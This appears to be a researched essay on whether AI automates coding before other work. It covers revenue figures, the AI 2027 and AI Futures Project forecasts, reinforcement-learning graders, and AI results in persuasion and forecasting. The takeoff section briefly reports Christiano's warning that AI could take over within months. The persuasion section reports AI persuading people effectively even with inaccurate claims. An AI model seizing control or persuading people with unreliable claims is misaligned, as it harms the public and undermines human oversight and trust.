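Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026). OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the figure. Press reports in mid-August had put it above $40 billion, so it would have had to rise by up to three quarters in less than seven weeks. That is possible, but the reports may have used different definitions. Reuters reported, citing a single source, that Anthropic's revenue run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August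 2026).

Together these come to about $135 billion a year. The total is uncertain by tens of billions of dollars, and it leaves out every other company that sells AI.

The data on how much of this comes from coding are older and cover only use. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that 37.2 percent of queries to Claude in early 2025 concerned computer and mathematical work, mainly software engineering. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* found that software development still accounted for more than a third of use that September. Anthropic (2026) reports that the majority of the most common uses in November 2025 conversations were again coding tasks.

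Programming's share of revenue could be much higher, because an agent that works on a program for hours uses far more computing power than a chat about a letter, and customers often pay by the amount of use. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so its figures are a poor guide to OpenAI's.

Coding and other work are also becoming harder to separate. Anthropic interviewed 58 customers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds, for a report it published in November 2026. According to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, more and more of them use coding agents to provide software for non-technical staff. Of 100 internal programs customers had built with AI, 80 automated manual work and 20 replaced existing software. If an accountant has an agent write a program that sorts invoices, the use counts as coding even though the benefit goes to accounting.

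Revenue can also understate or overstate value. A person who pays $20 a month and saves ten hours of work gains far more than the company earns, and free users may gain a lot while paying nothing. But a business may pay for tools it is only trying out, or for code that few people ever use. Most of the 58 customers described the benefit as more output or better service rather than lower costs, which makes it hard to put a price on.

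The table shows how much value each dollar of spending would need to give customers for the forecast to come true. It uses $200 billion as the minimum for "hundreds of billions". The 37 percent is Claude's share of queries from 2025, and the 70 percent is an invented higher case.

| Revenue counted | Amount | Value per dollar for $200 billion | Value per dollar for $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
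| All revenue of both companies | $135 billion | $1.50 | $7.40 |
| Without coding, if coding is 37 percent | $85 billion | $2.40 | $11.80 |
| Without coding, if coding is 70 percent | $41 billion | $4.90 | $24.70 |

### Where the forecast stands

The forecast has not had a proper test yet, because nobody has established that AI has doubled the pace of research. AI may have doubled it at Anthropic, but the estimate that includes other companies' models is a speedup of only 1.4 times.

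If METR's central estimate is right, Christiano's lower figure was probably correct. Customers would need to get only $1.50 of value from each dollar they pay OpenAI and Anthropic, even without counting other companies, and people usually value what they buy at more than its price. The revenue reports date from before October, so customers were already getting this value by the time the pace may have doubled. The models that helped Anthropic most were still unreleased, but Christiano had asked only for technically similar systems, and the public versions of Claude surely qualify.

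His median of $1 trillion looks too high for October 2026, though $300 billion would still be within the range he expected. Revenue has been growing very quickly, so the figure could still reach his median if the rest of the industry takes another year or two to double its pace.

This result would rule out an extreme form of the Coding-first view, in which AI transforms its own development while earning almost nothing elsewhere. A milder form could still be true. If coding brings in 70 percent of the revenue, the other professions together account for about $41 billion a year, which is small compared with what they pay their workers. But slow adoption might explain this rather than a lack of ability, since a hospital or law firm may take years to change how it works after AI becomes good enough to help. A breakdown of revenue by type of work would be more useful here than another estimate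 of how much code AI writes.

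## Forecasts in which automated coding comes first

People who now expect programming to lead point to how companies train models and what the companies want from them, and no longer argue that AI will have a special sense for code. A company can have a model write a program, test it and train the model on the attempts that pass, without anyone reading the code. It can't grade legal advice or a treatment plan as easily. Companies have an extra reason to want good coding agents, because their own researchers can use them to build the next model.

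In the Redwood Research post on large software tasks, Greenblatt forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50 percent time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

The best-known forecast built on this argument is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). It describes an invented company, OpenBrain, that focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. OpenBrain automates coding first, then research, and has AI far beyond human ability by around the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later stressed that 2027 was the single most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project, run by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has revised the forecasts several times since.

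### The milestones

The forecasters have changed their milestones along with their dates, so a date means little without the definition behind it.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does any coding task in AI research that a company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply |
| Automated coder | The company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
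| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, so that it can automate all white-collar work |
| Superintelligence | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder by how many agents a company can run and how fast they work. With 5 percent of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 engineers would have 3,000 agents, doing as much coding as 90,000 copies of its best engineer. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not thinking of them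 or deciding which to run.

The automated coder is a weaker milestone because it has no such requirements for speed or numbers. A company could reach it while its engineers were still useful, as long as losing the AI would hurt the company more than losing the engineers.

### Dating the superhuman coder

In the first of their two methods, Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated METR's time horizons, starting from the 15-minute horizon that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had at 80 percent success. They then estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need on tasks like METR's. Jurkovic's median estimate was a month and a half of work, and Lifland's was 10 years. Lifland's estimate was so high because he thought that real work was harder than METR's tasks and that top engineers were faster than the people METR had timed.

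At 2,000 working hours a year, Jurkovic's requirement is about ten doublings above 15 minutes and Lifland's is about 16. Their median doubling time was 4.5 months, but they gave substantial odds that the trend would speed up or slow down. If it sped up, each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before, on the theory that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks. If it slowed down, each doubling would take 10 percent longer than the one before. The dates below follow from these numbers, counting from March 2025.

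| Trend | Ten doublings (Jurkovic) | Sixteen doublings (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | December 2028 | Spring 2031 |
| Each doubling 10 percent shorter | August 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| Each doubling 10 percent longer | Early 2031 | Early 2039 |

Their simulation also added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they release, and accounted for AI speeding up its own development.

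The forecast depends more on the choice of curve than on the required horizon. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. Lifland's 80 percent range for the required horizon went up to 1,200 years, but on this curve AI reaches 1,200 years about four months after it reaches 10 years. Lifland gave the upward bend a 45 percent chance, and Jurkovic gave it 40 percent. When a critic complained that the curve was arbitrary, Lifland agreed that it was fairly arbitrary and said that without any such bend, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, though still above 10 percent.

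The second method started from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic predicted that AI would reach a score of 1.5 on five of these tasks in 2026, better than about 95 percent of human attempts. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months it would take to close each gap at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

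| Gap between the benchmark and the job | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests supplied and only a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
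| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The forecasters disagreed most about how long AI would take to learn to work without tests. FutureSearch expected 18 months and Jurkovic three. This step also matters most for the argument from training. If AI leads in coding because code is easy to test, it may lose much of that lead on the parts of the job that have no tests. Lifland and Jurkovic based their estimates on how much worse AI does on RE-Bench when it can't make several attempts and keep the best. This evidence is indirect, since RE-Bench still gives the AI a clear goal and a score.

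In *Comments on AI 2027*, a reader objected that forecasters who list gaps in this way have a poor record, because people usually discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real job. The entry for overlooked gaps is meant to allow for such discoveries, but nobody can estimate it from data.

After combining the two methods with other considerations, Lifland gave a median of 2030 for the arrival of the superhuman coder, Jurkovic gave 2028 and FutureSearch gave 2033. All three 80 percent ranges extended to 2040 or later.

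### How coding was meant to pull research along

In the scenario, a superhuman coder speeds up AI research by taking over most of the engineering work. This leads to an AI that can also choose the experiments, which speeds up research far more. A step that would take human researchers five years takes one year if research goes five times as fast, and about ten weeks if it goes 25 times as fast. With these speedups, the scenario goes from full coding automation to superintelligence within 2027.

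The same effect shortens the wait for the superhuman coder itself, since AI that can do some of the coding already helps a little. Lifland and Jurkovic raised the speed-up gradually between the present and the milestone. In their example, AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end. They wanted the extra speed (the part above 1) to grow exponentially. It starts at 0.1 and ends at 7.5, so halfway there it is

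√(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 0.87

and progress goes 1.87 times as fast. But their code left out the step of subtracting 1 and adding it back, which gave 3.06 instead. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged the error in December 2025 and said it had moved the model's median by about nine months.

### Later dates, then much earlier ones

The AI Futures Project replaced this work in December 2025 with a single model, in which AI automates coding first and then research taste, the skill of choosing promising experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. According to the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new forecast for full coding automation is about three to five years later than the old model's. A large part of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before it can do all the coding.

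The new model still relied on time horizons to predict when the automated coder would arrive. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that the model was far too sensitive to time horizons. Changing a single parameter, which sets whether each doubling gets easier, could move the predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model treats coding and research taste as one ability, so coding can't advance ahead of research, and it still predicts almost complete automation of AI research in the early 2030s.

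AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

By August, Kokotajlo and his colleagues had also found a replacement for time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If U is the uplift now, A is the uplift at which AI counts as an automated coder, and the extra speed doubles every d months, the wait is

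d × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. These imply a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

This method avoids having to decide how long a horizon is enough, but it depends on the present uplift, which nobody knows well. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on METR's follow-up trial with developers. Anthropic's staff had estimated about 4. With the other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 moves the date to September 2027 and 1.04 moves it to spring 2030. Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates.

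Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) next updated their forecasts, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's November report on the pace of research at Anthropic. They calculated from the report that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this much acceleration by November had been below 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

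| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Jurkovic 2028, Lifland 2030, FutureSearch 2033 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 for all the forecasters |

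Halstead and Lifland therefore expect AI to take over research in 2027, although in August they expected it to take over coding in 2029 or 2030.

They reached the 2027 date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's ratings of how much work AI leads gives late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only the August model's simulated histories in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. Those histories depend on combinations of assumptions that the forecasters had recently thought improbable.

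The update also depends heavily on one company. METR's lower estimate includes other laboratories' models, and if AI caused 80 percent of the increase in that estimate, it made progress only about 1.3 times as fast. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is very worried herself, calling for much more and better evidence.

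Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of the update but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thought forecasters were reacting late to evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving.

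### How the forecasters graded themselves

In February 2026, two of the forecasters, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65 percent, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent in July, and by August they estimated 70 to 90 percent.

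These averages combine measures as different as benchmark scores, data centres and revenue. In the February grading, company revenue was at 80 percent of the predicted level, and it later overtook the prediction. The speed-up that AI gave to research, which matters most for whether automated coding leads to a takeoff, was at only 17 percent. Nine months later, the project estimated that this speed-up was ahead of schedule. Either AI's contribution grew extremely quickly in 2026, or at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

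The OpenAI data that Naam set against METR's trend also fall well short of the scenario, and he writes that the difference is widening.

### How far coding leads in these forecasts

AI 2027 forecast that coding would be automated less than a year before AI became better than people at everything. At 65 percent of the forecast's pace, that lead would be about a year and a half.

The November update gives no date for coding alone, but its contributors' estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. The most confident of them think AI will probably take over AI research and become able to do all other white-collar work by the end of the same year. In the LessWrong discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one commenter expected a longer gap than Lifland did, with the automated coder arriving earlier and top-expert-dominating AI later.

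How quickly the gap closes depends mainly on how fast AI's research taste improves. Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about what happens after coding is automated, and AI Futures Project says the biggest reason is that they expect different rates of improvement.

These forecasts fit the Coding-first view, even though a gap of a year sounds like the Same-time view, which allows for some spread. The forecasters expect a short gap because they expect research to be going so fast. If it went ten times as fast as before, a one-year gap would contain ten years of ordinary progress. By that measure, coding would be a decade ahead of other work when AI masters it. Anyone who doubts the speed-up but accepts the rest of the forecast should therefore expect coding to lead by many years.

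### Models in which the whole economy moves

Tom Davidson's model, published in 2023 as *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, ranks all cognitive tasks, in research and in the rest of the economy, by how much effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do them. It has no separate milestone for coding. Effective compute increases when a company uses more computing power or finds algorithms that do more with the same power. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks, which makes research and the economy more productive and speeds up the growth of effective compute.

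In this model, AI starts contributing to AI research only somewhat before it contributes to the wider economy. Davidson still predicted a fast transition. His median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. By the start of that period, AI would already be doing a fifth of the economy's cognitive work, or could if businesses adopted it, so governments and the public would have much more warning than in AI 2027.

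Davidson has since made a simpler model of what happens if better software alone, running on the same number of chips, is enough to keep progress accelerating. Lifland and colleagues used it in November. If that condition holds, the model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but they can't use it to determine whether the condition holds.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, went further than Davidson in *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D* (2025). They argued that research and development accounts for only a modest part of economic growth, so automating ordinary work across the economy would be worth far more than automating scientists. They added that a researcher's job needs many abilities besides reasoning, such as operating software and equipment and keeping a long project on course, and that an AI with all of them could do most other jobs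 too. They therefore expected AI to transform much of the economy before it fully automated research.

The point about economic value doesn't settle the order in which fields are automated, because an AI company will automate its own research if it can, even when the rest of the economy is a bigger market. AI research is also easier to automate than most science, since almost all of it happens on computers. The argument about abilities is more relevant, and it fits the agents of 2026, which did the engineering for whole research projects but made poor decisions about what to investigate.

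### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. They expected AI to automate coding early and research very late. In the 2016 survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, they expected AI research to be fully automated long after truck driving, shop sales and surgery.

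*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports on a 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents. Their combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and at least a 50% chance that it could download and fine-tune a language model without help. The forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047.

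The survey also asked when machines could fully automate every human occupation, and the date for even odds was 2116, 69 years later than for outperforming humans at every task. A machine that outperforms humans at every task should be able to do every job, so the difference comes largely from how the researchers surveyed understood the wording. Any single date from the survey is therefore unreliable, although the order of the milestones may be more informative.

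The near-term forecast dates for coding were too late. The 2022 respondents expected AI to write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine, in about 2027. Programmers were already using AI for tasks of this size in 2022, and the 2023 respondents moved the date to about 2025. The 2028 dates also look late, because agents were rebuilding much larger programs by mid-2026.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

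The researchers were off by a few years on coding, but they weren't necessarily wrong to put AI research so much later. They may have underestimated progress on every task by a similar factor, which would leave the order unchanged.

### From "coding first" to a rapid takeoff

The argument that a lead in coding will produce a rapid takeoff has several premises, and its critics reject different ones.

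These forecasts begin with AI automating coding well before most other work. Christiano rejected this claim in 2022, and Erdil and Barnett's argument about abilities is also a reason to doubt it for an engineer's full job. Few people now dispute it for code that comes with a specification and tests.

These forecasts assume that automated coding will then make AI research much faster. Naam questions this premise because he doubts that AI does as well in real research as on the benchmarks. The AI Futures Project itself weakened the premise in December 2025, when it lowered the speed-up it expected from partly automated coding, and strengthened it again in November 2026.

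Next, the faster research has to give AI good research taste soon. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed implicitly rejected this by predicting that AI research would be automated so late. Kokotajlo and Lifland both accept it but disagree about how quickly AI's taste will improve.

Progress must also not be held back by other limits. Researchers need ideas, but they also need computing power to run experiments, and Erdil and Barnett doubt that plentiful ideas can make up for scarce experiments. In Tadepalli's simulations, progress kept accelerating only about half the time, which leaves the question open. A reader of AI 2027 also thought it implausible that computing power and algorithms would each keep improving exponentially after 2028, even at the halved rate the forecasters had assumed.

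The final premise is that AI which excels at AI research will soon excel at other work. This is in some tension with the premise that coding comes first. If one general ability underlies every field, success at research should carry over, but then coding should not have been far ahead. Coding can lead if abilities are mostly separate, but then somebody has to train the AI for each of the other fields. The forecasters can answer that automated researchers would do this training very quickly. The automated researchers would still need data from those fields, and some of it, such as patient outcomes over ten years, can't be collected faster.

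A takeoff could also be rapid without a lead in coding, as in Davidson's model. In November 2026, Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking in a personal capacity, warned of a reasonable chance that the world was six months from a disaster that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. His forecast is about speed and doesn't depend on coding being far ahead of other fields.

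## Why some fields moved earlier than others

How long programming keeps any lead depends on what caused it. Forecasters who expect automated coding to come first stress that a computer can test code. Other explanations are that programming is written work with a huge number of public examples, and that AI companies have put unusual effort into it. All three explanations fit the general pattern, in which AI advanced early in programming and mathematics and late in driving, physical work and operating software through a screen. The cases that fit badly are more useful for telling the explanations apart.

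### How a test becomes training

Once a language model has learned to predict text, companies improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe the ingredients as a task, an environment to work in and a grader. For a fault in a program, the process runs roughly like this:

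1. The company gives the model a copy of the project, a description of the fault and tools for reading and running code.
2. The model makes many separate attempts, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
3. The grader runs the project's tests on each result and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.
4. The training program adjusts the model so that what it did in better-than-average attempts becomes more likely, and what it did in the others less likely.

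Suppose 2 of 64 attempts pass. The average reward is about 0.03, so each success is 0.97 above average and each failure is 0.03 below. If all 64 fail or all 64 pass, no attempt is better than any other and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. At a 2 percent success rate, the chance of at least one success is 73 percent with 64 attempts and 92 percent with 128.

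The same training suits both programming and mathematics because only the grader has to change. In mathematics, the grader compares the model's final answer with the known one, and the model usually needs no tools. This training suits most professional work badly because a person has to read every attempt. Professionals took 109 minutes on average to check one attempt at a GDPval task, so grading 64 attempts at a single task would take them about 116 hours.

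Mathematics problems with known answers are easier to check than code, because tests can pass bad programs and fail good ones. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) gives this as one reason why training a small model to pick the best of several solutions improved it more in mathematics than in code. Training on mathematics also made the model better at picking code, while training on code helped little with mathematics. If progress depended only on ease of checking, these mathematics problems should be slightly ahead of programming, which is consistent with the one-month gaps between the olympiad results. Proofs are harder to check, since a correct final answer doesn't show that the argument is sound.

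Work with no single right answer needs a different grader. The training recipe in *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) uses test cases for code, exact matching for many mathematics and science problems, and reward models for looser answers. A reward model is a second AI model that scores the first one's work. For search tasks, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is preferable. If it gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that the first is preferable is

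1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

When a reward model scores one answer two points higher than another, it predicts an 88 percent chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The model is fast and cheap to run, but it doesn't test whether the answer is correct.

### Whether the training carries over

Training on checkable tasks can also improve performance on other tasks, which may keep programming and mathematics from pulling far ahead of other fields. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a mid-sized model on mathematics problems alone. Reinforcement learning raised its average on four mathematics tests by 26 points, its score on science questions by 15, and its score on programming problems by 11.

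The benefit was smaller outside reasoning. The model's average on four tests of conversation, following instructions and similar skills rose by about 8 points, but more than half of that came from one test, where it had started at only 10 percent. Its gains on the other three averaged 4 points. Carry-over also depends on the training method. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, its average on the same four tests fell by at least 16 points.

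In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the practice problems and the grader separately. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

| Practice and grader | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
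| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers helped a great deal with programming but only partly with conversation. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, drawn from many subjects, still scored only 30.3 on conversation.

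The last row is some evidence against the idea that coding leads because tests train it directly. Training on conversation improved programming almost as much as training on mathematics with checked answers, even though the reward model that graded the conversation was never shown a correct answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognize correct answers to some extent. The training may also have brought out abilities that the small model already had. HumanEval consists of short functions, so this result doesn't show that a reward model could train an agent to work on a program for days. Training with checked answers still gave the best result on the hardest contest problems, 14.3 percent against 11.7 percent.

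Another language model scored the conversations, and a pleasant reply is much easier to produce than sound legal advice. But the experiment makes it seem less likely that fields with checkable answers will keep their lead permanently, because open-ended quality improved a lot once the researchers had a grader for it.

### Examples and the form of the work

Programmers have published a vast amount of code, and they do nearly all their work in text. An agent can read a file, run a command and see the error message without interpreting an image or moving a mouse. Training on such work is also cheap to set up. Barber and Denain report that copying a coding project costs so little that an environment often holds just one task, whereas a replica of a website costs around $20,000 and a good replica of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. One researcher told them that many replicas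 are too buggy to be useful.

Screen-based work shows that ease of checking can't be the whole explanation. A computer can easily test whether an agent has filled in a spreadsheet correctly or found the cheapest flat on a website. Yet METR found computer use about two years behind software in 2025, and many of the failures were misplaced clicks. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture, although a count is easy to grade.

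Physical work is also difficult because the AI has to control a robot. In a January 2026 note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, when the best models' time horizons on software tasks were already several hours. A coding agent can also practise by making 64 attempts at once on copies of the same environment, which a robot can't do in a kitchen unless someone builds a simulation good enough to replace the real one.

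Having plenty of text doesn't guarantee that a field reaches human level early. Courts and legislatures publish a great deal of it, but legal work had the lowest acceptance rate in the study by Mertens and colleagues, slightly below computer and mathematical jobs. One possible reason is that published judgments contain the finished reasoning but not what the lawyer asked the client.

The unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 are a better test of whether AI needs examples. Although a computer scores them, AI could barely play them in March 2026. It had improved enormously by September, so a shortage of examples held it back only briefly.

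### What the companies paid for

AI companies have reason to focus on coding because it sells well and they can use better coding agents themselves. Simon Willison writes in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that the major laboratories spent all of 2025 competing to build the best coding model. Anthropic's Claude models are unusually strong in software, which suggests that such effort makes a difference.

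No laboratory publishes its spending on training environments by field. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Their interviewees named coding and office workflows as the main areas of growth, and one thought mathematics might be shrinking. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic is the largest buyer of both coding and computer-use environments and spends tens of millions of dollars a year with specialist suppliers. That is far below $1 billion, but the two figures may cover different fields and suppliers, and neither separates coding from computer use.

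Even $1 billion would be small beside OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development, which was about $19 billion. How a laboratory divides its computing power between fields would be better evidence of its priorities than its purchases are, but nobody outside knows the division.

The commercial explanation doesn't fit mathematics well, since few customers pay for olympiad proofs and yet AI reached gold level in olympiad mathematics a month before it did in programming. Mathematics tasks cost very little to produce, which may have made up for the small market. The explanation doesn't fit driving well either, because heavy spending did not produce fast progress in a field that involves cameras, physical control and a very low tolerance for mistakes. Wing VC notes that Scale AI got most of its early revenue from a handful of companies working on self-driving cars,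 including Tesla, but Tesla's time horizon grew far more slowly than software's.

### Persuasion without a test suite

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, found that AI reached human level early in persuasion, even though each attempt takes up a real person's time and can't be checked in seconds. This suggests that AI can reach human level early in a field without fast automatic checks.

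Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, were paid to prepare, and could earn a bonus for doing well. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, but AI still moved ratings 4.1 points more than they did.

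AI's replies averaged 294 words and started in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When AI was held to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters but still matched some of the best debaters in the world.

AI also outperformed professional canvassers in conversations on behalf of the charity Save the Children, raising donations by 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers. But five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

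Hackenburg and colleagues did the follow-up in September 2026, so the policy conversations took place between about November 2025 and April 2026. AI won its first gold at the programming olympiad in August 2025 and reportedly outscored every contestant there a year later. On this measure, persuasion reached the level of the best specialists at about the same time as programming.

General-purpose models did this with written instructions and no special training by the researchers. The text format and the training data explain the result better than how easily answers can be checked, since a persuader in a text chat mainly has to produce relevant facts and arguments quickly, and the training data are full of both. Reward models may also have helped, because training a model to give answers people prefer could also teach it to convince them.

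Persuasion is a poor guide to other professions for two reasons. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, so a persuader, unlike a doctor, can succeed while being wrong. The gap between the average person and the best is also far smaller in persuasion than in programming. Ordinary volunteers moved ratings by 4.7 points and coached champions moved them by 9.7, so a steadily improving AI would overtake the best debaters soon after it overtook the average person.

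### Forecasts, which check themselves slowly

A forecast can be checked against what happens, but often only months later. Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill, because events given a 70 percent chance should fail to happen three times in ten.

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting contests, projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Metaculus reported that a team of AI systems nearly matched a team of ten professionals on 99 questions from the contest that ended in April, scoring 1.25 points lower on a scale where zero means equal accuracy. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The new gap was too small to distinguish from luck, although nine of the ten professionals each beat every individual AI system.

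The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* followed in July. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human predictions dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, while superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts. It also suspected that some AI systems were copying prices from prediction markets. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that its own comparison becomes less reliable as the human data age. The Metaculus contest avoids the problem of old data because its professionals and the AI systems answered the same questions during the same contest. The professionals' forecasts were also hidden from the AI systems.

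On 5 September an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time, with other AI systems in second and fifth place. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that the contest covers only about four months. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning system, which beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Winning did not require a large investment in forecasting, because general language models had already supplied most of the ability.

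Forecasting is partly checkable. A developer can give an AI only the information available on some past date, have it forecast an event whose outcome is now known, and repeat this with different instructions as often as necessary, whereas a person can't forget the outcome and try again. But Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by someone who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that the main advantage is research. He says AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. AI can look up how often similar events happened before, where people lack the time and have to rely on judgement.

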